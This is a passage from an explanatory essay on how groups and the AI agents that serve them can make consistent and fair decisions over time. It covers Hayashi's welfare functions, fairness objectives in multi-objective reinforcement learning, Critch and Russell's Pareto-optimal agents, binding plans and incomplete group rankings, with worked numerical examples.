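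Hayashi requires a group's successive judgements to be dynamically consistent, so that no later judgement contradicts an earlier one. Each later judgement must also satisfy, in its own right, any ethical principle that the group's first judgement satisfies. The weights on individual members can change with history, but the general form of the evaluation must stay the same.

Many familiar principles conflict with the requirement that a group ignore who is who each time it looks ahead. Suppose a group tries to maximize the lowest total utility. At the start it treats everyone alike, so swapping Alice's and Bob's futures makes no difference. Once Alice has received more than Bob, however, consistency requires the group to add past utilities to future ones, so it matters which of them gets the better future. The same conflict arises whenever a group wants to equalize utility over whole lives.

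Hayashi identifies a set of principles that do survive. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, satisfy Pareto, and be averse to inequality. It must also be separable across people, which means that members whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it. How well a dead person lived then doesn't change what the group chooses for the living. Finally, adding the same amount to everyone's utility must leave the ranking unchanged. The square-root rule violates this last principle, because it prefers 0.3 each to 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, but if both get 1 extra, it prefers 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob to 1.3 each.

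With at least three members, only two kinds of function satisfy all of these principles. One is a weighted sum of utilities. The other is

W = −(a₁e^(−λU₁) + … + aₙe^(−λUₙ)),

where the U's are the members' expected utilities, the a's are welfare weights and λ is a positive number that measures aversion to inequality. Like the square root, this function gives more credit for raising a low expectation than a high one.

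The formula also works for two people, so we can apply it to Diamond's coin. We set λ = 1 and give Alice and Bob starting weights of 1 each. Alice gets the good if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the group can give the good to Bob, toss again, or give it to Alice after all.

| Choice on tails | Alice's overall expectation | Bob's overall expectation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Bob | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.21 |
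| Toss again | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Give it to Alice | 1 | 0 | −1.37 |

The group gets the same scores if it makes the calculation after the coin has landed tails, provided it updates its weights. Alice had a half chance of a utility of 1, so the group multiplies her weight by e^(−½), or about 0.61. Bob would have got nothing on heads, so he keeps his full weight. The group also multiplies λ by the probability of tails, which halves it. It then gives Bob the good because it now judges that to be best. The same calculation gives Machina's mother a reason of her own to refuse Ben a second toss. As Hayashi notes, if Ben could always get a second toss after losing, he would win three times out of four.

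Suppose that in the fable, utility equals consumption and Ant and Grasshopper start with equal weights. Grasshopper's larger summer meal lowers his weight for the winter. For any positive λ, the group then lets Ant keep the whole unit, since even with it Ant's total is no higher than Grasshopper's.

### A group that remembers can still choose badly

The group's judgement depends on what members would have received if things had gone differently, which depends partly on what the group would have done. In Case Two, the group chooses between equal shares and a split of 1.6 and 0.5, with λ = 1 again. Suppose the coin lands heads, so the larger share would go to Alice. If the group would have taken the split on tails, Alice would have had only 0.5 and Bob 1.6, so Alice now has the larger weight. The split then scores −0.70 and equal shares −0.74, so the group takes the split. But if the group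 would have chosen equal shares on tails, Alice and Bob have equal weights, and the split scores slightly less than the −0.74 for equal shares.

So the group can settle into either pattern. If it always takes the split, Alice and Bob each expect 1.05, and if it always chooses equal shares, each expects 1. In both patterns, the group judges each choice best when it makes it, given what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Counting past chances removes the conflict between the group's plan and its later judgement, but it doesn't ensure the group has the right plan.

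Hayashi's formula also makes concern for equality fade. λ is multiplied by the discount factor each period, so with a factor of 0.9, about a third of it is left after ten periods. Under risk, λ shrinks in proportion to the probability of what has happened. Suppose a flood occurs that the group thought had a 1% chance, and Alice and Bob had equal prospects otherwise. With λ = 1, the group would normally prefer equal shares to 1.6 and 0.5, but after the flood λ is 0.01 and the group chooses the unequal shares.

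This follows from judging everything by overall expectations. What happens after an unlikely flood barely affects what anyone could expect beforehand, so even a large inequality after the flood counts for little. Someone who cares about equal results will find this hard to accept, since the survivors have to live with the inequality however unlikely it was.

If members have different beliefs, the weighted sum needs updating too. Each member's weight rises or falls with the probability that member gave to what happened. In the bet on the estate, Alice's weight after a warm winter is therefore nine times Bob's, and the group gives her everything that remains. It takes the bet that both members want and then honours it, which a group with fixed weights wouldn't do. But its only reason for favouring Alice is that she was more confident of the event that occurred.

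Hayashi's theorems imply that, within his class of functions, a dynamically consistent group can ignore past utilities only if it maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and so has no concern for equality. If members also disagree about probabilities, the weights must still depend on which event occurred.

### Epstein and Segal's quadratic function

In 1992, the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed another function that favours Diamond's coin. Theirs is quadratic, which means that it can include squares and products of the members' expected utilities. A simple example is

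W = A + B + AB,

where A and B are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Giving either of them the good scores 1, and the coin toss scores ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25.

Hayashi reports that Epstein and Segal also discussed how a group could update such a function consistently. Suppose Alice gets the good on heads, the coin lands tails, and a and b are what she and Bob can now expect. Alice's overall expectation is ½ + ½a and Bob's is ½b. If we substitute these into W, we get

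½ + ½a + ¾b + ¼ab.

The updated function is still quadratic, but Bob's expectation now has a larger coefficient than Alice's. The score is 1.25 for giving Bob the good, about 1.19 for tossing again, and 1 for giving Alice the good. Substituting a linear expression into a quadratic gives a function that is at most quadratic, so the group can repeat the update after every chance event. Hayashi uses the same strategy with a different function and extends it to members with different beliefs.

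Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that this repairs dynamic consistency, but they consider the violation of dominance, which remains, more serious. Like the square-root rule, the quadratic function can rank a toss that reduces the value of the good above an outright gift. If the toss reduces the value from 1 to 0.9, it scores 0.9 + 0.45², or about 1.10, against 1 for the gift, although either result of the toss scores only 0.9. Under the updated function, the group should honour the draw, but this doesn't explain why it should have given up some of the good's value to hold one.

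Redescribing outcomes does explain this, because losing fairly makes the result itself better. Fleurbaey and colleagues therefore study groups that count lost chances when they evaluate final results, which makes dominance much easier to satisfy. They find that the conflict remains in another form, because a group that must also satisfy certain separability conditions still has to choose between giving priority to the worst-off and respecting members' own preferences about risk.

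### Two objectives in machine learning

Researchers face the same choice when they train a program to serve several people. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. It follows a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state. Designers usually try to include everything relevant in the state, so that the program can ignore how it got there. Such a state has the Markov property. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each person or goal has a separate reward, and designers need a welfare function to combine the total rewards, called returns.

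An agent acting for a group can apply the welfare function to expected returns (the ex ante view) or calculate the welfare of each possible set of returns and then average (the ex post view). Suppose a program gives one unit a day to Alice or Bob for two days, and welfare is the sum of the square roots of their totals. Welfare is 2 if each gets one unit and about 1.41 if one person gets both.

| Policy | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare of returns |
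|---|---|---|
| Always choose Alice | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Toss once and give the winner both units | 2 | 1.41 |
| Toss a coin each day | 2 | 1.71 |
| Toss on the first day, then choose whoever missed out | 2 | 2 |

The ex ante measure ranks the last three policies equally, although one of them always leaves somebody with nothing. The ex post measure favours the last policy, which requires the program to remember who got the first unit. The program wouldn't need memory if it followed a calendar that assigned the first day to Alice and the second to Bob. But if chance decides who gets the first unit, the program can't use a calendar to determine who should get the next one.

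*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for the ex post objective, covering welfare functions that sort people's returns from lowest to highest and weight them by rank. Suppose the lowest return gets the largest weight, and Alice has received 10 units and Bob 2. The next unit should go to Bob. If their past rewards were reversed, it should go to Alice, even though the program faces the same state.

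Adding everyone's cumulative reward to the state solves the problem. The program's reward at each step is then the increase in welfare that its action causes. In the two-day case, the first unit is worth 1, and the second is worth 1 if it goes to the other person and 0.41 if it goes to the same one. These amounts add up to the final welfare, so ordinary single-reward methods work again.

However, a record of rewards leaves out the chances people had. After Diamond's coin has landed but before anyone gets the good, Alice and Bob have both received 0, just as before the toss. If the program applied the square-root rule to what each could still expect, it would toss again. To stop after one toss, it would also have to track the chances people had and lost, as Hayashi's weights do.

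Another approach is to evaluate whole policies from the start. *FairDICE* (2025) does this for programs that learn from recorded data. It maximizes the welfare of expected returns, using functions that flatten as returns rise, which favours an even distribution. One such function is the logarithm, which ranks policies the same way as the product rule that Garrabrant's couple used. Standard methods don't apply to this objective, because the welfare of a total isn't the sum of the welfare of its parts.

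*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single network that can serve many sets of preference weights. One version ignores the past, another adds accrued rewards to the state, and a third chooses actions at random with learned probabilities. The paper reports that memory and randomization both improve fairness. In the two-day case, tossing a coin each day also scores higher than always choosing Alice on both measures. Recent work therefore uses both objectives, and a designer who chooses between them takes a side in the dispute between Diamond and his critics.

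### Members who discount the future differently

A program that serves several people may need memory even if fairness is not one of its goals. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves this for members who discount the future at different rates. Pitis assumes that each member and the group maximize expected utility and are dynamically consistent, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value is then a weighted sum of the members' values.

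Suppose that tomorrow's options differ only for Alice. A gain of 1 to her tomorrow is worth her discount factor today, so the group values it at her weight times her discount factor. But the group also discounts tomorrow's total by its own factor, which makes the gain worth her weight times the group's factor. These two values are equal only if the group's discount factor equals Alice's. By the same argument, it must also equal Bob's, so a group with fixed weights can't satisfy the axioms if Alice and Bob discount differently.

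Pitis gives the example of an agent that values both play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever is worth 1.00. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, which is worth 3.20. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

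He solves this by multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working as planned. The program needs to store only one extra number for each objective. For members with fixed discount factors, this is the rule Hayashi had found for his weighted sum.

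The rule gives more and more of the weight to whoever is most patient. In this example, after ten days work counts more than 350 times as much as play. The preferences people had on the first day also settle everything that follows. Pitis objects that the current generation shouldn't have to carry out its ancestors' preferences forever, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the group combines its inherited weights with the weights that the current generation would start with, so the influence of early preferences gradually fades.

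He tests this in a version of the example where the agent's tastes change over the first ten days, until it values only occasional play. If the inherited weights keep 98% of their influence at each step, the agent plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.198 by the first day's standards, almost as much as the original plan's 3.200. If each day's agent follows only its own weights, the result is worth 2.635.

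The first planner loses so little from the compromise because that planner hardly cares about the distant future. The compromise could work less well for a group that used it to honour a fair draw. If the group delayed handing over the good, the memory of the draw would fade, and the loser would gradually regain a claim to another toss.

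## Binding the agent to one plan chosen at the start

A group doesn't have to rely on its memory of a draw if, before anything happens, its members choose a complete plan, with a move for every choice point they might reach, and give it to an agent that has no authority to revise it. Unlike a resolute group, which could change its mind but declines to, this agent can't change the plan, so the plan stays in force even if the losers stop believing in it or new people take over.

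### The umpire and the ropes

Game theorists have long reasoned as if players could commit to one plan at the start. In 1928, von Neumann claimed that we lose nothing by analysing a game as if each player chose a single strategy covering every situation that might arise. Hammond told Mongin that in von Neumann's later book with Morgenstern, each player privately announces a strategy to an umpire, who carries it out. In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond compares his consequentialism to von Neumann's principle, because both imply that it makes no difference whether an agent moves step by step or commits to a strategy at the start.

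But Hammond doesn't think decision makers usually have an umpire. In his 1992 paper, he objects that people rarely commit themselves irrevocably, so they can usually change their minds. In the interview, he accepts von Neumann's claim only for a few special cases, such as decisions by one person or a team, and two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Even for one person, the claim fails if their preferences change inconsistently over time.

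Homer's Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens sing and then sail on, but he knew that once he heard them he would steer for the rocks. If he ignored this, he would be wrecked, and if he took it into account, he would have to stay out of earshot. Instead, he had his crew tie him to the mast. Hammond calls this "lateral thinking", because Odysseus added an option to his decision tree. A group can likewise bind its agent only if it has a means of doing so, such as a trust deed or software that no member can override. Odysseus's crew, who weren't allowed to hear the song, gained little compared with staying away. A binding plan can serve some people much better than others, so it matters who chooses it.

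If the group has such a device, Hammond's argument for expected utility is much weaker. The umpire may make moves the group would reject if it decided again, but the group no longer chooses at those points. The group can use the square-root rule to compare whole plans, violate independence, and still get the prospect it ranked highest. In Case Two, the agent takes the split however the coin lands, and each member expects 1.05.

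A plan also prevents mistakes that a group can make without any uncertainty. Hammond describes a tree in which one branch leads to a choice between a and d, and the other to a choice between b and c. We can give Alice and Bob these utilities:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Bob | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Alice and Bob both prefer b to d and a to c. Suppose the group takes the first branch, intending to choose a. It can no longer choose b, and Alice and Bob disagree about whether a or d is better. An agent instructed only to avoid options that are worse for everyone could now choose d, although both members would have been better off with b. If the agent has a plan to choose a, it doesn't need to remember why d was a mistake.

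### Why a bound agent can look like an expected-utility maximizer

The members still have to choose a plan. They should at least avoid any plan if another would raise one member's expected utility without lowering anyone else's. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies the remaining plans, which are called Pareto-optimal. In the paper, the members could be people, companies or states that jointly build or acquire an agent, such as a robot or a corporation.

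Suppose we plot each plan as a point on a graph, with Alice's expectation on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. If the agent may also draw lots between plans at the start and then follow the winning one, it can reach every point on the straight line between any two plans. The feasible points then form a shape with no dents. A Pareto-optimal plan lies on the upper-right edge of this shape, and we can draw a straight line through it that leaves the whole shape on one side. All points on this line have the same weighted sum of expectations, with weights that depend on the line's slope, and no feasible plan has a higher sum.

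Every Pareto-optimal plan maximizes some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Conversely, any plan that maximizes such a sum is Pareto-optimal if all the weights are positive. Critch and Russell also allow weights of zero, but then the converse can fail. If Bob's weight is zero, a plan that wastes his share can have the same weighted sum as one that doesn't.

For example, suppose the committee's good is worth 1.1 to Alice and 1 to Bob. If Alice's weight is 10 and Bob's is 11, giving the good to either of them scores 11, and so does tossing a coin (5.5 + 5.5). An agent bound to toss the coin and honour the result therefore acts as an expected-utility maximizer with those weights could, although the tie gives such a maximizer no reason to prefer the coin.

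In Case Two, equal weights fit the plan of always taking the split. They also fit what the agent does after the toss, since the split totals 2.1 and equal shares total 2. The members could therefore get the same behaviour by building an agent that maximizes the plain sum of their utilities, without binding it to a plan.

The members need not have chosen the plan by adding up utilities. If they choose the plan with the highest product of their expected utilities, as Garrabrant's couple do, a small gain for Alice raises the product in proportion to Bob's expected utility, and vice versa. Near the chosen plan, the rule therefore acts like a weighted sum in which each person's weight is the other's expected utility. We can only work out these weights once we know which plan the couple chose.

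### Weights that change from one problem to the next

An expected-utility maximizer uses the same weights in every problem, but Garrabrant's couple don't. They choose Boston over Atlanta when those are the only options, but plan on Atlanta as a fallback when Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California. Let a be Alice's weight and b be Bob's. With only the two cities available, Atlanta has the larger weighted sum if

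a + 0.2b > 0.4a + 0.6b,

which means that Alice's weight must be more than two-thirds of Bob's. Adding the chance of California multiplies both sides by 0.2 and adds the same amount to each, so the condition stays the same. An agent with fixed weights therefore prefers the same city in both cases. If Alice's weight is exactly two-thirds of Bob's, the agent is indifferent both times and could make the couple's choices, but the weights would explain neither choice.

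Allowing lotteries doesn't remove the difference. With only two cities, the couple's product is highest if they give Atlanta a 5/12 chance. For a weighted sum to fit this choice, Alice's weight must be exactly two-thirds of Bob's. When California is also possible, they still do best to choose Atlanta for certain as their fallback. To fit their expectations of 0.52 and 0.84, Alice's weight must be about 1.6 times Bob's.

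The couple's choices become more uniform if one plan covers both problems. Suppose they plan before they know whether the Californian company is hiring, and the probability that it is hiring is ½. If it is, Bob has his 80% chance of a job. Otherwise, they choose between the two cities.

| If the company isn't hiring | Fallback if it is | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
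| Boston | Atlanta | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.331 |
| Boston | Boston | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.304 |
| Atlanta | Boston | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.392 |
| Atlanta | Atlanta | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.395 |

They now choose Atlanta in both cases, although they would have chosen Boston if they had waited to learn that the company wasn't hiring. A Pareto-optimal plan has a single set of weights for everything it covers. So if members with shared beliefs made one plan for every decision they would ever face, their agent would look like an expected-utility maximizer throughout. Their concern for fairness would affect which weights it used and how it broke ties. It therefore matters when the members make the plan and how much it covers, as it did for the resolute group.

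### Plans that settle bets

If the members have different beliefs, the weights can have to change even within a single problem. In Critch and Russell's main example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and a robot will divide it between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

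If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. But if it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights can produce this plan. If Alice has less than a third of the total weight, the robot gives Bob the whole cake, and if she has more than two-thirds, it gives the cake to her. In between, it halves the cake, whatever the colour. Breaking ties by colour doesn't help either. If Alice has exactly a third of the weight, for example, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, so she can never expect more than 20.

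Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent has to adjust the weights as it learns. With two members, it chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(action) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(action),

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights and o is everything the agent has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability that Alice originally gave to those observations, assuming the agent would act as it did. E₁ is her expected utility from the action and what follows, using her own beliefs updated on the same observations. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for Bob. The theorem extends to any number of members.

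The proof uses an imaginary coin, which decides at the start whether Alice's or Bob's view of the world is correct, with probabilities equal to their weights. Only the utility of the person whose view is correct counts. A plan's expected utility in this imaginary problem is the weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's own expected utilities, so the best plan is also Pareto-optimal for them. As the agent learns more, it updates the probability that the coin chose Alice, which gives the new weights. It can then act on these weights without consulting the rest of the plan.

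In the bet on the estate, equal starting weights become ½ × 0.9 and ½ × 0.1 after a warm winter, the same 9 to 1 ratio as under Hayashi's updating rule. Critch and Russell derive this change in weights from Pareto optimality, so an agent that ignores it can miss opportunities that every member would welcome.

The agent doesn't always have to give one person everything. Suppose there is no lawyer's fee and each member's utility is the logarithm of their share of the estate. The agent then divides the estate in proportion to the weights, so Alice gets 90% and Bob 10% after a warm winter, with the shares reversed after a cold one. Before the winter, each finds this plan as good as getting about 72% of the estate for certain.

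Small disagreements can also have large effects over time. Suppose Alice thinks each month has a 60% chance of being warmer than average, Bob thinks it has a 40% chance, and neither changes their mind. Every warm month multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and every cold month divides it by 1.5. If the true chance is 50%, they are equally wrong, but after 100 months there is a better than one-in-three chance that one of them has more than 57 times the other's weight.

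Someone who rejects spurious unanimity will object to such a plan. The agent takes the bet on the estate, although it knows that the lawyer's fee will leave less to divide. In the cake example, total utility is 40 if the robot halves the cake but only 30 if it gives one person the whole cake.

Critch and Russell consider how attractive a shared agent is to people who could each build their own. If Alice and Bob each expected a utility of 22 from building their own agents, neither would join a project that halved the cake, but both would join one that settled their bet. Critch and Russell hope that such agreements could help rival nations share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones. This is a good practical reason to accept some bets, but it doesn't show that an impartial planner should make them on people's behalf.

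The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If hearing each other's opinions would change their minds, as in the missing will and urn cases, they should talk before they choose a plan. Critch and Russell suggest that future agents could help people share information, perhaps in exchange for changes to those people's weights.

### Drawing lots over which agent to build

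Even if the members share beliefs, they may want an agent whose preferences don't match any fixed weighting of their utilities. Suppose an indivisible good is worth 1.1 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and they will fight over it unless they agree on an agent to allocate it. Each has a 30% chance of winning the fight. An agent that weights them equally would always give the good to Alice, so Bob would rather fight. A coin toss gives Alice an expectation of 0.55 and Bob 0.5, which is better for both than fighting, but no expected-utility maximizer prefers the toss to both giving Alice the good and giving it to Bob.

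In online discussions of how AI systems with different goals might merge, people have proposed holding a lottery, such as a coin flip, before building the merged agent. Alice and Bob build an agent that maximizes Alice's utility if the coin lands heads, or Bob's if it lands tails. Each gets the expected utility they wanted, and the finished agent maximizes expected utility either way.

The same method works for other Pareto-optimal plans. On the graph, any point on a straight part of the upper-right edge is a mixture of the two corners at its ends. Each corner is the only best choice for some fixed set of weights, so the members can draw lots between two agents, one with each corner's weights.

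This probably doesn't answer the case against expected utility. Alice and Bob have to decide that a lottery is best, and choose its odds, before the agent exists. The agent they end up with may care about only one of them. They still violate independence as a group, because they prefer the lottery to either agent. But the proposal confines that violation to the first choice, so the finished agent won't later want to run the lottery again.

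A more serious practical complaint is that the lottery can give one side priority indefinitely. This doesn't matter when the lottery allocates a single kidney, because nothing is left to decide after the draw. But if the agent will manage a company for decades, one draw could determine whose interests it serves throughout. The loser would then have a strong reason to back out before the agent is finished. If Bob learns the result early, he can support the project if he has won and try to stop it if he has lost.

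Drawing lots between one-sided agents can also be wasteful. If Alice and Bob toss a coin for the whole cake, each expects a utility of 15, but each would get 20 if they shared it. They can do better by using agents whose weights are closer together. For example, with a 90% chance of building an agent that halves the cake and a 10% chance of building one that gives it all to Alice, Alice expects 21 and Bob expects 18.

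If utilities add up, however, sharing may give the members no higher expectations than a single draw. Suppose an agent will allocate 100 goods, each worth 1 to whoever gets it. Whether it flips a fair coin once for all of them or gives them to Alice and Bob in turn, each person's expected utility is 50. Someone who ranks prospects only by these expectations must be indifferent between the two methods. But taking turns is a sensible way to break the tie, because it gives both Alice and Bob a continuing reason to support the agent, which matters if either could sabotage it.

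### When the losers want to leave

A member who does badly under the plan will want to change it, but if the plan is Pareto-optimal and the members have foreseen what might happen, no change will benefit everyone. Suppose that after a warm winter, some revision would raise both Alice's and Bob's expected utility. Both gave a warm winter some probability, so including it in the original plan would have raised both their expected utilities at the start. The original plan would then not have been Pareto-optimal. The members can therefore let the agent accept unanimous amendments without weakening the plan.

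This also protects Garrabrant's couple from the money pump. When the job falls through, switching from Atlanta to Boston raises Bob's utility by 0.4 but lowers Alice's by 0.6. The couple would switch if they applied their joint rule afresh, but Alice will veto it.

In a group of three or more, majority voting would not protect the winner of a lottery. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol draw lots for one good and Alice wins. Bob and Carol can vote to cancel the result and toss a coin between themselves, which raises each of their chances from 0 to ½. Requiring unanimity prevents this, but it also lets Alice veto any change that would make her worse off, however badly the others are doing.

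The losers may also be able to resist without permission. Critch and Russell note that their proposed contracts depend on people still being willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave for future work the usual case, in which members keep some control over the agent after it is created.

A plan can still be worthwhile if it binds people imperfectly. Suppose that whoever loses the bet on the estate can go to court and recover an amount x from the winner. Alice then expects

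0.9 × (0.9 − x) + 0.1 × x = 0.81 − 0.8x,

and Bob expects the same. Both still prefer the bet to an immediate equal split as long as x is below about 0.39. But if the court would divide the remaining 0.9 equally, they should halve the estate at the start and save the lawyer's fee.

### Events that nobody planned for

So far, the losers have wanted to change the plan because they disliked something they knew could happen. It is harder to object to a revision when something happens that nobody considered. A complete chess strategy specifies a move for every possible position. A perfect one exists in theory, but Hammond considers it inconceivable that anyone could find it. Most groups face problems with less definite rules and can't even list all the situations they should plan for.

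Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, concludes that an agent with limited resources needs a procedure for revising its decisions, not just a single strategy. After each decision, the agent should remove the parts of the decision tree it can no longer reach, add possibilities it had left out, and use the improved tree to choose its next move. He calls a tree that grows in this way "enlivened". Hammond lets the tree grow in ways that no list of possible states captures, whereas many earlier theories of unforeseen events assume that some larger list would include them all.

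His example is a village considering a deeper well. Its first analysis covers the cost of drilling, a more powerful pump, and the effects on local prices. It may then realize that the well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. This gives it the new option of paying for a geological survey before drilling. If the village had already bound an agent to its original plan, the agent might have to drill without the survey.

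Hammond recommends that an agent estimate the value of situations it can't analyse fully, much as a chess program scores a position without working out the rest of the game. The agent can then value flexibility even when it doesn't know what it will need it for. For a group, this is a reason to bind the agent to a decision procedure instead of a full list of moves. But the members may disagree about how to value an uncertain future, so they would need to agree on whose estimates the procedure should use.

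A natural procedure is to keep the current weights and use them whatever happens. This is simple if the members share beliefs, but it may be unfair. The weights that fit the couple's Atlanta plan reflect Bob's high chance of going to California, and they could be unsuitable if he unexpectedly received an offer from Denver. If the members' beliefs differ, the formula may not give useful weights at all. If neither Alice nor Bob gave an event any probability, both terms in the formula are zero when it happens. The agent can then do anything without violating the theorem, as Critch and Russell acknowledge. If Alice gave the event a probability of 0.001 and Bob gave it zero, Bob permanently loses all his influence when it happens, even if he had never thought of it.

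The members could instead agree to renegotiate after unforeseen events and follow the plan otherwise. This would let them respond to the groundwater problem without letting Bob cancel a bet just because he lost. But they would need a way to decide which events were unforeseen. After a very warm winter, Bob could say that he had never imagined temperatures that high, and Alice could reply that they had clearly bet on whether it would be warm. An outside arbitrator might settle such disputes, but the agent would then no longer be following a plan that nobody could revise.

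### People who join later

Even if the members foresee that others will join, they may find it hard to give newcomers a fair place in the plan. Suppose Carol joins after the warm winter, when Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. If Carol gets the average weight of 0.5, she counts five times as much as Bob, even though she might have made the same mistake about the winter had she been there. If she gets only 0.1, she starts with as little influence as Bob, even though she never made the bet he lost.

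The group can't use a new member's past predictions to set her starting weight unless she recorded them at the time. Otherwise, she could claim to have been certain of a warm winter and ask for extra influence. The formula is safer if it counts only her probabilities for events after she joins, but the group must still choose her starting weight.

If Carol has something the group needs, she can bargain over that weight and refuse to join if it is too low, but future generations can't bargain with the founders. Any concern for them in the founders' plan has to come from the founders' own utilities or from a separate ethical requirement. Pitis's proposal to let inherited weights fade would help later members, but it would also limit what the founders can promise each other, because a founder who accepts a small share today in return for more influence later needs that influence to last.

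### Regretting the stake

Even an original member may feel that the plan treats him unfairly once his beliefs change. Bob gave a warm winter a 10% chance, and he may now think he was foolish to be so confident of a cold one, but the agent will still reduce his weight based on his old belief.

Hammond's work on predictable regret helps distinguish two complaints Bob might have. If he used his evidence sensibly, he was only unlucky, but if he ignored a reliable forecast, he made a mistake he could have foreseen. Holding him to the plan may still be fair to Alice, who risked her own share in return, but it is less clear that he got what he had good reason to want.

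Hammond contrasts his account with one by Gilboa, who suggests calling behavior irrational for someone if, after seeing her choices analyzed, she would want to change them or choose differently in similar circumstances. Alice and Bob could apply this test before binding the agent by working out how much influence each would have after a run of bad predictions and asking whether they would still accept the plan. In the example with monthly temperatures, someone happy to risk a little influence each month might not realize how quickly the losses could accumulate.

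They could also limit those losses by guaranteeing each person a minimum share. With logarithmic utilities and no lawyer's fee, the unrestricted plan gives 90% of the estate to the winner of the bet and 10% to the loser, and each member considers it as good as receiving 72% for certain. If they raise the loser's guaranteed share from 10% to 25%, each considers the new plan as good as receiving 67% for certain. An equal split would give each of them 50%, so they keep about three-quarters of the benefit they expected from betting.

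Given their current beliefs, Alice and Bob both expect to be worse off with this guarantee, so the plan that includes it isn't Pareto-optimal. They would have a reason to accept it if they suspected that they were overconfident but didn't know which of their beliefs to change. Critch and Russell's formula can reflect that doubt only if Alice and Bob include it in their initial probabilities.

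## Leaving some options unranked

To bind an agent to one plan, Alice and Bob first have to settle how much each person's interests count. If they can't, the group could choose to rank one option above another only when its members agree, and leave every other pair unranked.

In Diamond's coin example, Alice prefers getting the good outright and Bob prefers the toss, so the group ranks neither option above the other. It may toss the coin, but it can't claim that tossing is better. The group's ranking violates completeness but satisfies ex ante Pareto. It also satisfies independence, because if mixing two options with the same third prospect leaves each member's ranking of them unchanged, it also leaves any agreement between the members unchanged.

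Leaving two options unranked is different from calling them equally good. If they are equally good, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other. But if they are unranked because Alice prefers A and Bob prefers B, adding €50 to A probably won't end their disagreement.

### Two Bayesians who can't compromise

Levi thought that individuals and groups can both be torn between conflicting values. Both sometimes have to act before they resolve such a conflict, and Levi didn't consider them irrational for doing so.

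In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish gave a mathematical reason to accept incomplete group rankings. They considered two Bayesians, people who maximize expected utility using their own probabilities. The two have different probabilities and different utilities, but they agree that at least one prize is better than another. As in Mongin's later theorem, the only expected-utility rankings that preserve every strict preference they share are their own two rankings. Neither of these works if the group must also side with a member who has a preference when the other is indifferent.

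A raffle shows why a halfway compromise fails. Alice and Bob will share whatever they win. Both value a car at 1 and nothing at 0, with a piano in between. With the first ticket, they win the piano if the local team wins its next match, and have a 45% chance of the car if it doesn't. With the second, they have a 55% chance of the car if the team wins, and win the piano if it doesn't.

| | Alice | Bob | Halfway |
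|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the team wins | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of the piano | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of the first ticket | 0.855 | 0.415 | 0.475 |
| Expected utility of the second ticket | 0.585 | 0.145 | 0.525 |

Alice prefers the first ticket because she loves pianos and expects the team to win. Bob prefers it because he expects the team to lose and would much rather have a chance of the car than a piano. A group that averages their probabilities and utilities picks the second ticket, even though both of them prefer the first. We can construct a similar pair of tickets for any other compromise between Alice's and Bob's numbers. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so as we move from Alice's numbers to Bob's, a ticket's advantage can be positive at both ends and negative in between.

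The 1989 result assumes that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, a 1991 sequel, lets the prize's value depend on the circumstances and still finds that a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions.

The group therefore has to give up either Pareto or a complete ranking, unless it copies one member. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish gave up the complete ranking. If the group discards some of the preferences Alice and Bob share to settle questions on which they disagree, it will struggle to persuade either of them to accept the result.

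This argument is weaker when the agreement is spurious. The group must still rank the bet on the estate above an equal split, because Alice and Bob both want to bet. Leaving other options unranked doesn't help anyone who thinks such agreement shouldn't bind the group.

### Swapping A for B and back again

A group with an incomplete ranking may also lose money. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing a workshop to share. Option A is near Alice's home, and option B is near Bob's. A-minus is A with a €50 fee. Alice prefers both A and A-minus to B, while Bob prefers B to both. They each prefer A to A-minus, so the group does too, but it doesn't rank B against either of them.

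They start with A. A broker offers to swap it for B, and they accept, since the group doesn't rank A above B. The broker then offers to swap B for A-minus, and they accept again, since the group doesn't rank B above A-minus either. They now have their original workshop and €50 less.

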